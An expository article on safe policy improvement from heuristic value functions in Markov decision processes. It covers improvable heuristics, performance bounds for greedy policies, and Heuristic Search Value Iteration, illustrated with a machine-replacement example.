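# Safe policy improvement from heuristic values: when acting greedily is guaranteed to do at least as well as the estimate

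## Background: values, backups and greedy policies

In a sequential decision problem, each action affects both the agent's immediate reward and the situation it faces next. An action with a high immediate reward can leave the agent in a poor position for a long time, so choosing well requires an estimate of the next situation's value. Exact values are often unavailable, so designers use a heuristic, a function that assigns each situation a guess of the best total reward obtainable from there. Safe policy improvement from heuristic values concerns when an agent can act on such guesses and still be sure of receiving at least a stated amount of reward.

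### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking an action in a state, the probability of each next state s' given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. Each period, the owner of a machine sees whether it is good or worn, then keeps or replaces it. Keeping a good machine earns 1, and the machine is worn next period with probability one half. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing a machine in either condition gives a reward of −0.5 and guarantees a good machine next period. An owner who considered only immediate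 reward would never replace the machine, because keeping it earns more in either condition.

With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one. Errors in the rewards add up in the same way, so an agent that overestimates every reward by 0.1 overestimates the value of every state by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99.

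A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Its value V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. With finitely many states and actions, a single policy achieves this maximum in every state, without memory or randomness.

In the machine example with γ = 0.9, the best policy keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. Its values, V*, are 5.34 starting from a good machine and 4.31 starting from a worn one. Never replacing the machine earns 3.45 and 2.00 from the same two states. At γ = 0.5, where the effective horizon is only two steps, never replacing becomes the best policy.

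### Backups and the greedy policy

A backup takes a guess about the future and moves it one step later. The agent counts one real reward, then applies the guess to whatever state comes next:

(Bh)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[h(s')]

Here h is any function on states, and E is the expectation over the next state s' after action a in state s. Two summaries of B do most of the work in this subject. The optimal backup T takes the best action in each state, and the policy backup T_π averages over the actions that a policy π takes:

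(Th)(s) = max over a of (Bh)(s,a)

(T_π h)(s) = average of (Bh)(s,a) over the actions π takes in s

The greedy policy π_h takes, in every state, an action with the largest backup of h, so T_π h = Th, where π = π_h. For another function g, the policy backup T_π g can be smaller than Tg, because a different action may have a larger backup of g.

If h = 0 in both states of the machine example, the backups are just the immediate rewards, so the greedy policy never replaces the machine, and Th is 1 for a good machine and 0.2 for a worn one. In a second backup, keeping a worn machine gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, and replacing it gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.40. Replacing is slightly better, so the greedy policy with respect to Th is already optimal. Inaccurate estimates can therefore still rank the actions correctly, since 1 and 0.2 are far from the optimal values of 5.34 and 4.31.

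Two properties of backups carry nearly all the later proofs.

**Backups preserve order.** If h ≤ g in every state, then Th ≤ Tg and T_π h ≤ T_π g in every state. The expectation in B weights next states by probabilities, which are never negative, so raising the guess in any state cannot lower a backup. Taking a maximum or an average over actions preserves the inequality.

**Repeated backups converge.** If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, then applying T repeatedly to any bounded h gives values that converge to V*, and applying T_π repeatedly gives values that converge to V^π. The proof uses the fact that adding a constant c to h in every state adds exactly γc to every backup. If h and g differ by at most d in every state, then h ≤ g + d, so Th ≤ Tg + γd by the order property. The same holds with h and g exchanged, so one backup shrinks the largest gap from d to at most γd. Since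 V* is the only bounded function that T leaves unchanged, k backups shrink the largest error in h to at most γ^k times its starting size. The same argument applies to T_π and V^π.

How long this takes depends heavily on the discount. Starting from zero, Rawat needs 6 rounds of backups to bring the machine's values within 0.01 of the truth at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the count is 59, and at γ = 0.99 it is 847. (Problems with continuous states and unbounded rewards need further conditions before either the convergence or the greedy policy is secure.)

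Acting greedily on V* is optimal, and an agent can compute V* by repeating backups until the values converge. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives two reasons why this approach often fails. It needs an accurate model of the rewards and transitions, which is hard to get for a robot in contact with the physical world. Each round of backups also has to cover every state, and n variables with M possible values each give M^n states, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion.

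### Where heuristics come from

A heuristic replaces some or all of that computation with a guess. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) describes the heuristic h as a guess of V* that the agent has before it interacts with the environment. The definition doesn't require the guess to be accurate, and how much we can say about its errors depends mostly on where it came from.

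Some heuristics encode domain knowledge. For a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, Cheng and colleagues wrote a heuristic by hand whose dominant term was −100 times the distance between the arm's tip and the target.

Planners more often solve a relaxed problem, a version of the task with some rule or cost removed. In the fifteen puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a 4 × 4 frame, a relaxed version lets tiles pass through each other. The number of moves left is then the sum of the tiles' distances from their places. Removing a restriction cannot make a task harder, so any error in the resulting estimate is optimistic.

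Heuristic values can also come from logged experience. In four simulated robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues saved policies at intermediate stages of training, ran them to collect data, and fitted a neural network to the total reward that followed each state. Such a fit approximates the value of the behaviour that produced the log, which may be far below V*, and estimation error can make the fit too high or too low.

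Finally, if the designer can evaluate an existing policy exactly, that policy's value function can serve as h. No policy's value exceeds V*, so this h never overestimates V*.

### Pessimistic and admissible heuristics

With rewards, a heuristic is pessimistic if it never exceeds V* in any state and admissible if it never falls below it. V* is both, and many heuristics are neither. The table gives five heuristics for the machine at γ = 0.9, each calculated from the rewards and transitions above. All five greedy policies keep a good machine, so the table shows only their choice for a worn one. Pairs of numbers are for a good and a worn machine, in that order.

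| Heuristic | h | Side of V* | Greedy choice when worn | Greedy policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 5.34, 4.31 | both | replace | 5.34, 4.31 |
| Value of never replacing | 3.45, 2.00 | pessimistic | replace | 5.34, 4.31 |
| Average return of a crew that replaces nine times in ten | −3.54, −3.62 | pessimistic | keep | 3.45, 2.00 |
| Optimal value if replacement were free | 6.90, 6.21 | admissible | keep | 3.45, 2.00 |
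| A guess of 6 and 3 | 6, 3 | neither | replace | 5.34, 4.31 |

The heuristic in the free-replacement row assumes that replacing a machine costs nothing, so it values a worn machine almost as highly as a good one. An agent that acts greedily on this heuristic in the real task, where replacing costs 0.5, therefore never replaces. Starting from a good machine, it earns 3.45, half of the heuristic's estimate of 6.90. Acting greedily on the crew's log leads to the same behaviour, but the agent then earns about 7 more than the log's estimate.

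The preference for low estimates may seem odd to readers who know classical search, where textbooks recommend admissible heuristics. Search problems usually count costs, and an admissible heuristic is then one that never overestimates the cost still to come. This property helps the A* algorithm, which scores each unfinished route by the cost so far plus the heuristic for the rest, and stops once a finished route has the lowest score. If the heuristic never overestimates, no unfinished route can end up costing less than its score, so the search can drop the alternatives without missing a better one. An overestimate could make it discard the best route.

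An agent that acts greedily commits to an action now, so it needs to know the least it can expect afterwards, which an optimistic estimate does not provide. Cheng and colleagues point out that pessimistic heuristics are the opposite of admissible ones. They conclude that inadmissible heuristics are desirable for learning a policy, a result they call counter-intuitive from a planning perspective.

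But making a heuristic pessimistic doesn't necessarily improve the greedy policy. Subtracting 10 from the free-replacement heuristic in both states makes it pessimistic, at −3.10 and −3.79. Every backup drops by the same 9, so the greedy policy does not change and still never replaces. The agent now easily exceeds the heuristic's estimate, but only because the estimate is so low. In general, pessimism also doesn't guarantee that the greedy policy does at least as well as the heuristic h. This is guaranteed if h never exceeds its own optimal backup, and Cheng and colleagues call such a heuristic improvable.

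### What "safe" means here

In this literature, a policy is "safe" if its value is no worse than a stated reference. A value includes only what the reward function includes, so a policy that is safe in this sense can still injure the machine's operator if the rewards don't reflect injuries. A value is also an expectation, so under a policy whose value is at least 3.45, the owner can still earn much less during a run of bad periods.

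If the reference is the heuristic's own value, the claim is that the greedy policy earns at least h(s) from every state s. The reference can also be an existing policy, often called the baseline, and then the claim is that the new policy earns at least as much. Gammelli and colleagues use the strict form of this second comparison, where one policy counts as at least as good as another only if its value is no lower in any state.

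The two references coincide when h is exactly the value of the existing policy. Otherwise, a new policy can be safe relative to one and unsafe relative to the other. Suppose the owner of the machine already replaces it whenever it is worn, and a consultant proposes the greedy policy computed from the old crew's log. The proposal is safe by a wide margin relative to the heuristic, since it earns 3.45 where the value from the log was −3.54. But it earns less than the owner's current policy, by 1.89 starting from a good machine and by 2.31 starting from a worn one.

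## When the greedy policy must do at least as well as the heuristic

A heuristic h is improvable if (Th)(s) ≥ h(s) in every state s. That is, every state has at least one action whose reward, plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state, is at least h(s). Checking this condition requires one round of backups and a model of the rewards and transitions, but not V*.

### The guarantee and its proof

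If h is improvable, the greedy policy π_h, written π from here on, earns at least h(s) from every state s. The proof uses only the facts that backups preserve order and that repeated backups converge.

1. The greedy policy takes the action with the largest backup, so T_π h = Th. Since h is improvable, T_π h ≥ h.
2. Apply T_π to both sides. Backups preserve order, so T_π(T_π h) ≥ T_π h ≥ h. Each further backup gives another inequality of the same kind, so the values never fall in any state.
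3. Repeated backups under π converge to V^π. Values that never fall cannot end up below where they started, so V^π ≥ Th ≥ h.
4. No policy earns more than V*, so V* ≥ V^π ≥ Th ≥ h.

The k-th function in this sequence is the total the agent would expect if it followed π for k steps and then received the heuristic value of the state it had reached. Line 2 therefore means that collecting one more real reward before using the heuristic never lowers the expected total. By line 4, every improvable heuristic is also pessimistic, so a designer who has checked improvability doesn't need to check pessimism separately.

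The machine example illustrates the sequence. Let h be the value of never replacing the machine, which is 3.45 when it is good and 2.00 when it is worn. The greedy policy keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. One backup under this policy gives 3.45 and 2.61, the second 3.73 and 2.61, and the third 3.85 and 2.86. The values keep rising until they reach 5.34 and 4.31, the values of the greedy policy.

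A different proof also gives the size of the improvement. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, use it for problems with a fixed number of steps, and Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan use it for discounted ones. It rests on an identity called the performance difference lemma:

V^π(s) − h(s) = E[ Σ γ^t · ( (Bh)(s_t, a_t) − h(s_t) ) ]

The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of an agent that starts in s and follows π. We call the difference inside it the one-step gain. It is the reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state, minus the heuristic value of the current state. When we add up the gains, each heuristic value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the rewards and −h(s) remain. The identity holds for any policy and any bounded h. If h is improvable and π is greedy, no gain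 is negative, so V^π(s) is at least h(s).

In the machine example, the one-step gain is 0 for a good machine and 0.61 for a worn one. Starting from a good machine, the greedy policy makes 3.10 discounted visits to the worn state. Multiplying 3.10 by 0.61 gives 1.89, which equals the rise from 3.45 to 5.34.

The guarantee at a given starting state requires Th ≥ h only in the states that the greedy policy can reach from there, because the other states contribute nothing to the sum in the identity.

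### Why a lower bound is not enough

A heuristic can be pessimistic in every state and still mislead the agent. This can happen in a problem with only two states, A and B. In state A, the agent can choose "cash", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "wait", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. In state B, the agent receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are V*(A) = 9 and V*(B) = 10. The heuristic value after the episode ends is 0.

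Suppose h(A) = 8 and h(B) = 0, both below the optimal values. The backup of waiting is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the backup of cashing is 1, so the greedy agent cashes. It earns 1 from A, where h is 8. Some policy can earn at least 8 from A, but h(B) is too low for the greedy agent to find it.

Now suppose we lower h(A) to 5 and raise h(B) to 6. The backup is 5.4 for waiting at A and 10 at B. Each is at least the value of h at that state, so h is improvable. The greedy agent waits and earns 9. The table adds two more heuristics.

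| h(A), h(B) | Largest backup at A | Improvable? | Greedy choice at A | Greedy policy earns from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 1 | no | cash | 1 |
| 5, 6 | 5.4 | yes | wait | 9 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | yes | cash | 1 |
| 8, 2 | 1.8 | no | wait | 9 |

The heuristic with values 1 and 0 is improvable, but the agent that follows it earns only 1 of the 9 available. The guarantee holds because h assigns 1 to A, but a guarantee of 1 is weak. The heuristic with values 8 and 2 is not improvable, even though its greedy policy is optimal. Improvability is therefore a sufficient but not necessary condition.

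The condition relates the values of neighbouring states, so h can be high at A only if it is high enough at some successor of A. In this problem, cashing has a backup of at most 1, so an improvable h with h(A) above 1 must have 0.9 × h(B) ≥ h(A). Waiting then has the larger backup, so the agent waits.

### Policy improvement as a special case

The policy improvement theorem in reinforcement learning is this guarantee with h set to V^π, the value of an existing policy π. One backup under π leaves V^π unchanged, and T takes the best action where T_π follows π, so TV^π ≥ T_π V^π = V^π. The value function of any policy is therefore improvable, and acting greedily on it gives a policy that is at least as good in every state. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) proves the theorem with the same steps as above. Greediness gives the first inequality, the order property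 extends it to repeated backups, and these converge to the new policy's value.

Gammelli and colleagues add that if the new policy is no better than the old one in any state, the old policy was already optimal, because V^π then equals its own optimal backup and only V* has that property. An agent that can evaluate its policies exactly can repeat the step until the policy stops improving.

Improvability extends the theorem to functions that are not the value of any policy. The heuristic with h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 6 is an example, because every policy earns 10 from B. An exact V^π is rarely available, so the wider condition is useful for checking whether another function gives the greedy policy the same guarantee that V^π would.

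### Where the term comes from

Zhang and Zhang (2001), in *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration*, call a value function V "uniformly improvable" if V ≤ TV. They studied problems in which the agent cannot see the state and has to plan over belief states, which are probability distributions on states. There are infinitely many belief states, and an exact round of backups over all of them takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Zhang therefore ran several faster rounds, which back up only selected belief states, between exact rounds.

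To keep a faster, inexact round from undoing earlier progress, they required each such round to turn V into some U with V ≤ U ≤ TV. Any such U is also uniformly improvable, because TU ≥ TV ≥ U. If the starting function is uniformly improvable, each exact round moves the estimate towards V* in every state and never past it. With the inexact rounds added, value iteration needed only a few exact rounds on all their test problems.

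Zhang and Zhang used the condition to make an algorithm converge. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2011) adopted the term and proved the guarantee for the greedy policy. It considers problems with costs and no discount, in which the agent has to reach a goal. Without a discount, repeated backups may not shrink errors, and a bad policy may never reach the goal. Hansen showed that if the heuristic is uniformly improvable (with costs, this means that one backup never raises it), the greedy policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and costs no more than the heuristic value. Repeated backups under the greedy policy never raise the value, so the policy's total cost is finite. In these problems, any policy that might never reach the goal has infinite cost from at least one state, so the greedy policy must reach the goal with probability 1.

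Hansen also gave a simple way to find a first uniformly improvable heuristic, which is to use the cost of a policy that picks every action at random. Such a policy will eventually, by chance, match a successful policy for long enough to reach the goal, so its cost is finite. That cost is uniformly improvable because it is the value of a policy.

The shorter name came from work on learning, where Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal called a function f improvable with respect to a policy π if T_π f ≥ f. A year later, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan replaced π with the best action and presented the improvable heuristic as a novel concept. The inequality was twenty years old by then, and Hansen had already worked out what it implies for the greedy policy. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan's own contribution was to use it in an unknown environment, where a good heuristic lets the agent learn with a shorter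 horizon.

### The opposite condition in classical search

Classical search has a similar-looking condition, called consistency, with the opposite effect. With costs, a heuristic is consistent if, for every move, its value in a state is at most the cost of the move plus its value in the resulting state. With rewards, this becomes h(s) ≥ (Bh)(s,a) for every action a, or h ≥ Th, which is the reverse of the improvability condition h ≤ Th.

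If h is consistent, repeating the optimal backup never raises it and converges to V*, so h is admissible. Similarly, an improvable heuristic is pessimistic, and V* is the only bounded function that is both consistent and improvable. Cheng and colleagues describe the two conditions as related ideas about opposite kinds of heuristic. Consistency restricts every action in a state, because a single action with a backup larger than h breaks it, while improvability requires only one action whose backup is at least h.

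The free-replacement heuristic for the machine is consistent. One backup with the true replacement cost lowers its value in the worn state from 6.21 to 5.79 and leaves the other state's value at 6.90. Neither value rises, so h ≥ Th, but the drop in the worn state means that h is not improvable.

The fifteen puzzle has the same problem. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, with no discount, and h is minus the sum of the tiles' distances from their places. One move changes that sum by exactly one, so the heuristic is consistent. In some positions, the empty square is in its own corner and both tiles next to it are in place, but other tiles are not. Every legal move then pushes a tile out of its place. The largest backup is 2 below h, because the move has a reward of −1 and lowers h by 1. A greedy agent makes one of these moves and may then slide the same tile back and forth forever. A* can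 recover because it keeps track of alternative routes, which a greedy agent does not do.

### When the condition almost holds

Few heuristics will satisfy Th ≥ h exactly in every state. Let the violation ε be the largest amount by which h exceeds Th, so that Th ≥ h − ε everywhere. The greedy policy then satisfies

V^{π_h} ≥ h − ε/(1−γ)

The proof lowers the heuristic until it passes. Let c = ε/(1−γ) and g = h − c, so that g is lower than h by the same amount in every state. Lowering h by c lowers every backup by γc. Therefore

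Tg = Th − γc ≥ h − ε − γc = h − (1−γ)c − γc = h − c = g

So g is improvable, and its greedy policy has value at least g. The heuristic h has the same greedy policy, because going from h to g lowers all the backups in a state by the same γc and leaves their order unchanged. Therefore V^{π_h} ≥ g = h − ε/(1−γ).

"Every state" includes the state after the problem ends, which we treat as paying 0 forever. In the cash-or-wait problem, if a designer started with h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 6 and lowered both by 70 but left h at 0 for the end state, the backup of waiting would fall from 5.4 to −57.6. The backup of cashing would stay at 1, so the agent would switch from waiting to cashing.

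*The Choice Function Framework for Online Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that if one backup under a policy π lowers a function V by at most δ in any state, then V^π is at most δ/(1−γ) below V. This holds for any policy, including those that aren't greedy.

The greedy policy can fall short of the heuristic by the full ε/(1−γ). The free-replacement heuristic h has a violation of 0.42 at the worn machine, so at γ = 0.9 the floor is 4.21 below h, at 2.69 for a good machine and 2.00 for a worn one. The greedy policy never replaces the machine. It earns 3.45 from a good machine, a little above the floor, and exactly 2.00 from a worn one. It only reaches the floor from a worn machine because that machine stays worn, so the policy falls short by another 0.42 at every step.

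The same bound is useless in the cash-or-wait problem. With h(A) = 8 and h(B) = 0, the largest backup at A is 1, so ε = 7 and the bound guarantees a return of at least 8 − 70 = −62 from A, but every policy earns at least 1 from there. The bound is loose because the factor 1/(1−γ) allows for a violation of 7 at every step, while the greedy agent encounters only one and then stops. Applying the performance difference lemma to the agent's actual path gives 8 − 7 = 1, which is exactly what the agent earns.

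Hansen explains the factor by treating discounting as a chance of 1−γ that the problem ends after each step, which makes the expected number of steps 1/(1−γ). In problems without a discount, the bound is the violation multiplied by the expected number of steps before the greedy policy reaches the goal, so it can be much smaller for states near the goal than for distant ones.

The shift argument also shows that improvability alone is easy to achieve. Subtracting a large enough constant from any bounded heuristic makes it improvable without changing the agent's behavior. The free-replacement heuristic with 10 subtracted is improvable for this reason. A heuristic should therefore be judged by how close it can stay to V* while remaining improvable.

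### What the condition is worth

Many heuristics instead come with a guarantee that h is within some ε' of V* in every state. By a standard result, the greedy policy then loses at most 2γε'/(1−γ) compared with the optimal policy. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove this bound for a family of risk-penalising objectives that includes ordinary expected reward as a special case.

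For expected reward, the result follows from the bound for arbitrary policies. Since h is at most ε' below V*, the greedy policy chooses an action whose backup of h is at least V* − γε'. Replacing h with V* in that backup can lose another γε', because h may be too high in the next state. So one backup under the greedy policy lowers V* by at most 2γε', and adding this up over the effective horizon gives 2γε'/(1−γ).

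If h is also improvable, the greedy policy has value at least h. Since h is at least V* − ε', the loss is at most ε'. Using V^π ≥ Th instead of V^π ≥ h reduces this bound to γε'. At γ = 0.99 and ε' = 1, the standard bound allows a loss of 198, while the ε' bound allows a loss of 1.

A loss near 198 is possible. Suppose a tenant can either pay 1.97 per period to stay in a room or leave for free, after which they pay and earn nothing. The optimal value is 0 both in the room and outside. Suppose the heuristic is wrong by 1 in each state, with h = 1 in the room and h = −1 outside. At γ = 0.99, staying has a backup of −1.97 + 0.99 = −0.98 and leaving has a backup of −0.99. The greedy tenant therefore stays in every period, which gives a value of −197. This cannot happen with an improvable heuristic, because a value of 1 in the room would require an action with a backup of at least 1, and both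 backups are negative.

This difference also affects how much data or computation an algorithm needs. Mortensen and Talebi study an agent that can sample next states from a simulator. They give one sample size sufficient to estimate the optimal values to within a given error, and another sufficient to find a policy with the same maximum loss. The second is larger by a factor of 4γ²/(1−γ)², ignoring logarithmic terms, because they have to use the standard bound to get from accurate values to a good policy. At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 39,000. They also report that earlier work on ordinary expected reward achieved the same rate for both tasks, at least for some levels of accuracy, so the gap can sometimes be avoided. But those proofs rely on rewards adding up, which the risk-sensitive objectives don't allow.

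Another way to avoid the penalty is to keep the estimate improvable throughout. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) does this with sampled backups. The algorithm subtracts a small margin from each one, so that with high probability the result is an underestimate. If the result is higher than the state's current value, the algorithm adopts the new value and the action that produced it. Otherwise it keeps the old value and action. The values v and the policy π then always satisfy T_π v ≥ v, so v ≤ V^π ≤ V*. Once v is within a given distance of V*, so is V^π, which removes a factor of 1/(1−γ)² from the running time (10,000 at γ = 0.99).

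Hansen states the general result that if a value function is uniformly improvable, any bound on its distance from the optimum also bounds its greedy policy's distance from the optimum. The bound can come from any method and can differ from state to state.

The agent can also compute such a bound without knowing V*. If no one-step gain exceeds c, then raising h by c/(1−γ) in every state makes it consistent, and a consistent heuristic is never below V*. So V* is at most h + c/(1−γ). When h is the value of never replacing the machine, the largest gain is 0.61, so V* is at most 6.09 above h and the greedy policy loses at most 6.09. It actually loses nothing, so this bound is loose as well.

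Hansen tried the corresponding bound for undiscounted problems on a small grid. Two squares end the problem with rewards of +1 and −1, and each move from any other square has a reward of −0.04. He began with the value of moving at random, then alternated between evaluating the policy and acting greedily on its value. The bound on the remaining loss was 46.0 after the first round, 16.9 after the second, 0.30 after the third and 0 after the fourth. The early bounds are of little use, because even moving at random loses at most about 2.3 from any square, but an agent could use the later ones to decide when to stop.

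### Combining several heuristics

A designer with several improvable heuristics can take the largest value in each state, and the result is also improvable. For two heuristics, let m be the larger of h₁ and h₂ in each state. Since m ≥ h₁, the order property gives Tm ≥ Th₁ ≥ h₁. Likewise, Tm ≥ h₂, so Tm ≥ m. Acting greedily on the combined heuristic therefore guarantees at least the higher of the two lower bounds in every state.

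Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal built a method of imitation learning on this fact. Their learner has access to several suboptimal policies, such as hand-written rules for balancing load between computers. Each policy may be good in different situations. In one of their examples, two policies have equally poor returns, but switching between them is optimal. The value of each policy is improvable, so the maximum of the values is too. An agent that acts greedily on this maximum does at least as well as each policy in every state.

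They compared this with a simpler rule that follows, in each state, whichever policy has the highest value there. The simpler rule is also safe. But if one policy is best everywhere, the simpler rule just follows it, while the greedy agent looks one step ahead and can improve on it. Neither rule is always better, because both choose again at each step, while the maximum is calculated as if the agent will follow a single policy from then on.

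All of this assumes the values are known. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), which uses the same maximum as its baseline, points out that such policies are usually black boxes to the learner, with unknown value functions. The learner then has to estimate those functions, and the maximum of several noisy estimates may no longer be improvable.

Averaging improvable heuristics is less safe, even with exact values. Let state A lead to either B or C, each of which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.9. Suppose two heuristics both have h(A) = 9. The first has h(B) = 10 and h(C) = 0, and the second swaps those two values. Each is improvable because one of the two moves from A has a backup of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Their average still has 9 at A but only 5 at both B and C. The largest backup at A is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than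 9, so the average is not improvable.

The failure does no harm in this small problem because both moves earn 9. It does harm if we add a third action at A that earns 5 and ends the problem. An agent that acts greedily on either of the original heuristics still earns 9, but one that acts greedily on their average compares 4.5, 4.5 and 5, and takes the 5. It earns 4 less than the 9 given by both heuristics.

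The average is not improvable because the two heuristics support the value at A through different actions. If a single policy π satisfies T_π h ≥ h for both heuristics, their average is also improvable, because the backup of an average under a fixed policy is the average of the backups.

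## Keeping a guaranteed lower bound while planning with a known model

A planner that knows the rewards and transitions can compute Th, check whether h is improvable, and then raise h towards V*. Replacing h with Th everywhere keeps the guarantee but requires a backup in every state, which is impractical in large problems. Planners therefore raise the bound in a few places at a time while keeping it improvable.

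### Safe partial updates

If V is improvable, so is any U with V ≤ U ≤ TV, which is the lemma behind the inexact rounds of Zhang and Zhang. A planner can therefore raise the values of any states, in any order, and keep the guarantee, as long as it lowers no value and raises none above its backup.

In the machine example, the value of never replacing is 3.45 for a good machine and 2.00 for a worn one, and the backup for the worn machine is 2.61. Raising only the worn machine's value to 2.61 gives an improvable function. If it is raised to 4 instead, the function is not improvable, even though 4 is below the optimal value of 4.31. The largest backup for a worn machine is then 3.8, from keeping it, so the greedy policy never replaces the machine and earns 2.00, less than the heuristic value of 4.

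The planner also needs an improvable function to start from. Zhang and Zhang use a constant, the smallest reward in the problem divided by 1−γ. Each step earns at least the smallest reward, so backing up the constant never gives a lower value. For the machine, the constant is −0.5/0.1 = −5.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Zhang and Zhang developed the lemma for partially observed problems (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the state. After each action, the agent receives an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, whose probability depends on the state. The agent summarises its past actions and observations in a belief, a probability distribution over states, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each step.

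The belief can take the place of the state. An action's reward at a belief is the average of its rewards over the states, and each possible observation has a known probability and leads to a new belief. Backups, improvability and the guarantee for the greedy policy carry over. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the planner cannot store a value for each one.

The planner instead keeps a set of vectors, each listing a fixed plan's value from every state. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief, so one vector gives the plan's value at every belief. The planner's bound V at a belief is the highest value that any vector in the set gives there. A backup at a single belief b produces a new vector that equals TV at b and is nowhere above TV, so half of the lemma's condition holds automatically.

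The other half, V ≤ U, can fail because a new set of vectors built from a few beliefs may fall below the old bound at other beliefs. To ensure it holds, Zhang and Zhang solved linear programs to find such beliefs, performed backups at those beliefs too, and continued until none were left.

On seven of eight small test problems, with 2 to 16 states and γ = 0.95, this method reached a policy within 0.01 of optimal between 1.3 and 173 times faster than ordinary value iteration. Ordinary value iteration needed 125 to 214 exact rounds on these problems, while the new method needed 3 to 5, plus 173 to 670 rounds that each take less computation. On the eighth, an aircraft identification problem, the new method took under 8 hours. After 40 hours, ordinary value iteration could still only guarantee a policy within 33 of optimal.

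A simpler way to satisfy V ≤ U is to keep all the old vectors and add the new ones. Zhang and Zhang tried this, and it was slower on the five problems that took longest, partly because the set accumulates vectors that no longer matter. Later planners used this approach anyway because they update only a small part of the belief space.

### Heuristic Search Value Iteration

The best-known of these planners is Heuristic Search Value Iteration (HSVI), from 2004. It keeps a lower bound and an upper bound on V* and works to close the gap between them at the agent's initial belief (Smith and Simmons, *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, online edition 2012).

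To set its initial lower bound, HSVI computes the total reward an agent would get by taking each action forever and always receiving that action's worst reward. It uses the largest of these totals as the lower bound at every belief. For the initial upper bound, HSVI solves the relaxed problem in which the agent sees the state, which gives a value for each state. At other beliefs, it interpolates between known points. The interpolation is valid because an agent that learns which of two beliefs is correct can do at least as well as one that must act on their mixture.

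HSVI chooses which beliefs to update by running trials, each of which follows one path of actions and observations from the initial belief. At each belief it takes the action with the largest backed-up upper bound. If that action is poor, updates lower its upper bound until another action has a higher one. Choosing by the lower bound would not work, because updates to a poor action can only raise its lower bound, so HSVI might never try the better one.

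HSVI then follows the observation with the largest product of probability and excess. The excess at a belief t steps from the start is the amount by which its gap exceeds ε/γ^t. This threshold grows with t because the gap that an action contributes at a belief is γ times the probability-weighted average gap at the next beliefs. Gaps of ε/γ^t at beliefs t steps away are therefore enough to reach a gap of ε at the start.

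After a trial ends at a belief with no excess, HSVI goes back along the path and locally updates both bounds at each belief. It adds a vector to the lower bound and a point to the upper bound, each computed by a backup of that bound.

**Stopping rule.** HSVI runs trials until the gap at the initial belief is at most ε. Each trial must end, because ε/γ^t eventually exceeds any initial gap. If that gap is 20, ε is 1 and γ is 0.95, no trial goes deeper than 59 steps. The worst-case bound on the number of updates is still about 10^85 for a problem with 13 actions and two observations, but Smith and Simmons call this bound conservative and report that HSVI is much faster in practice.

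The machine example illustrates the whole procedure if the owner can no longer see the machine's condition or its earnings. Suppose the machine is known to be good at the start. If the owner keeps it, the probability that it is worn is 1/2 after one period, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three. At γ = 0.9, the best policy keeps the machine for three periods and replaces it in the fourth, which earns 4.36. An owner who could see its condition would earn 5.34.

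Always keeping the machine yields a reward of at least 0.2 per period, so the lower bound starts at 2 everywhere. With ε = 1, the first trial goes ten steps deep and makes ten updates, and the second makes four. The table gives the bounds for a machine that is known to be good.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Greedy policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 5.34 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
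| After the first trial | 3.84 | 4.88 | 1.04 | 4.19 |
| After the second trial | 4.02 | 4.86 | 0.83 | 4.19 |

The gap is now below 1, so HSVI stops. The policy that acts greedily on the lower bound replaces the machine one period too early and loses 0.17 compared with the best policy.

### Why the gap limits the regret

The regret of a policy is the amount by which its value falls short of V*. HSVI can limit it without knowing V*, because the following inequalities hold at every belief and after every update:

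lower bound ≤ value of the greedy policy ≤ V* ≤ upper bound

The initial lower bound is improvable. Each local update keeps the old vectors and adds one that is at most the backup everywhere, so by the lemma the bound stays improvable. The basic guarantee then gives the first inequality. The upper bound satisfies the opposite condition, h ≥ Th, so it never falls below V*. (Smith and Simmons call both bounds "uniformly improvable", meaning that a backup moves each of them towards V*.) The greedy policy's value and V* both lie between the bounds, so they differ by at most the gap.

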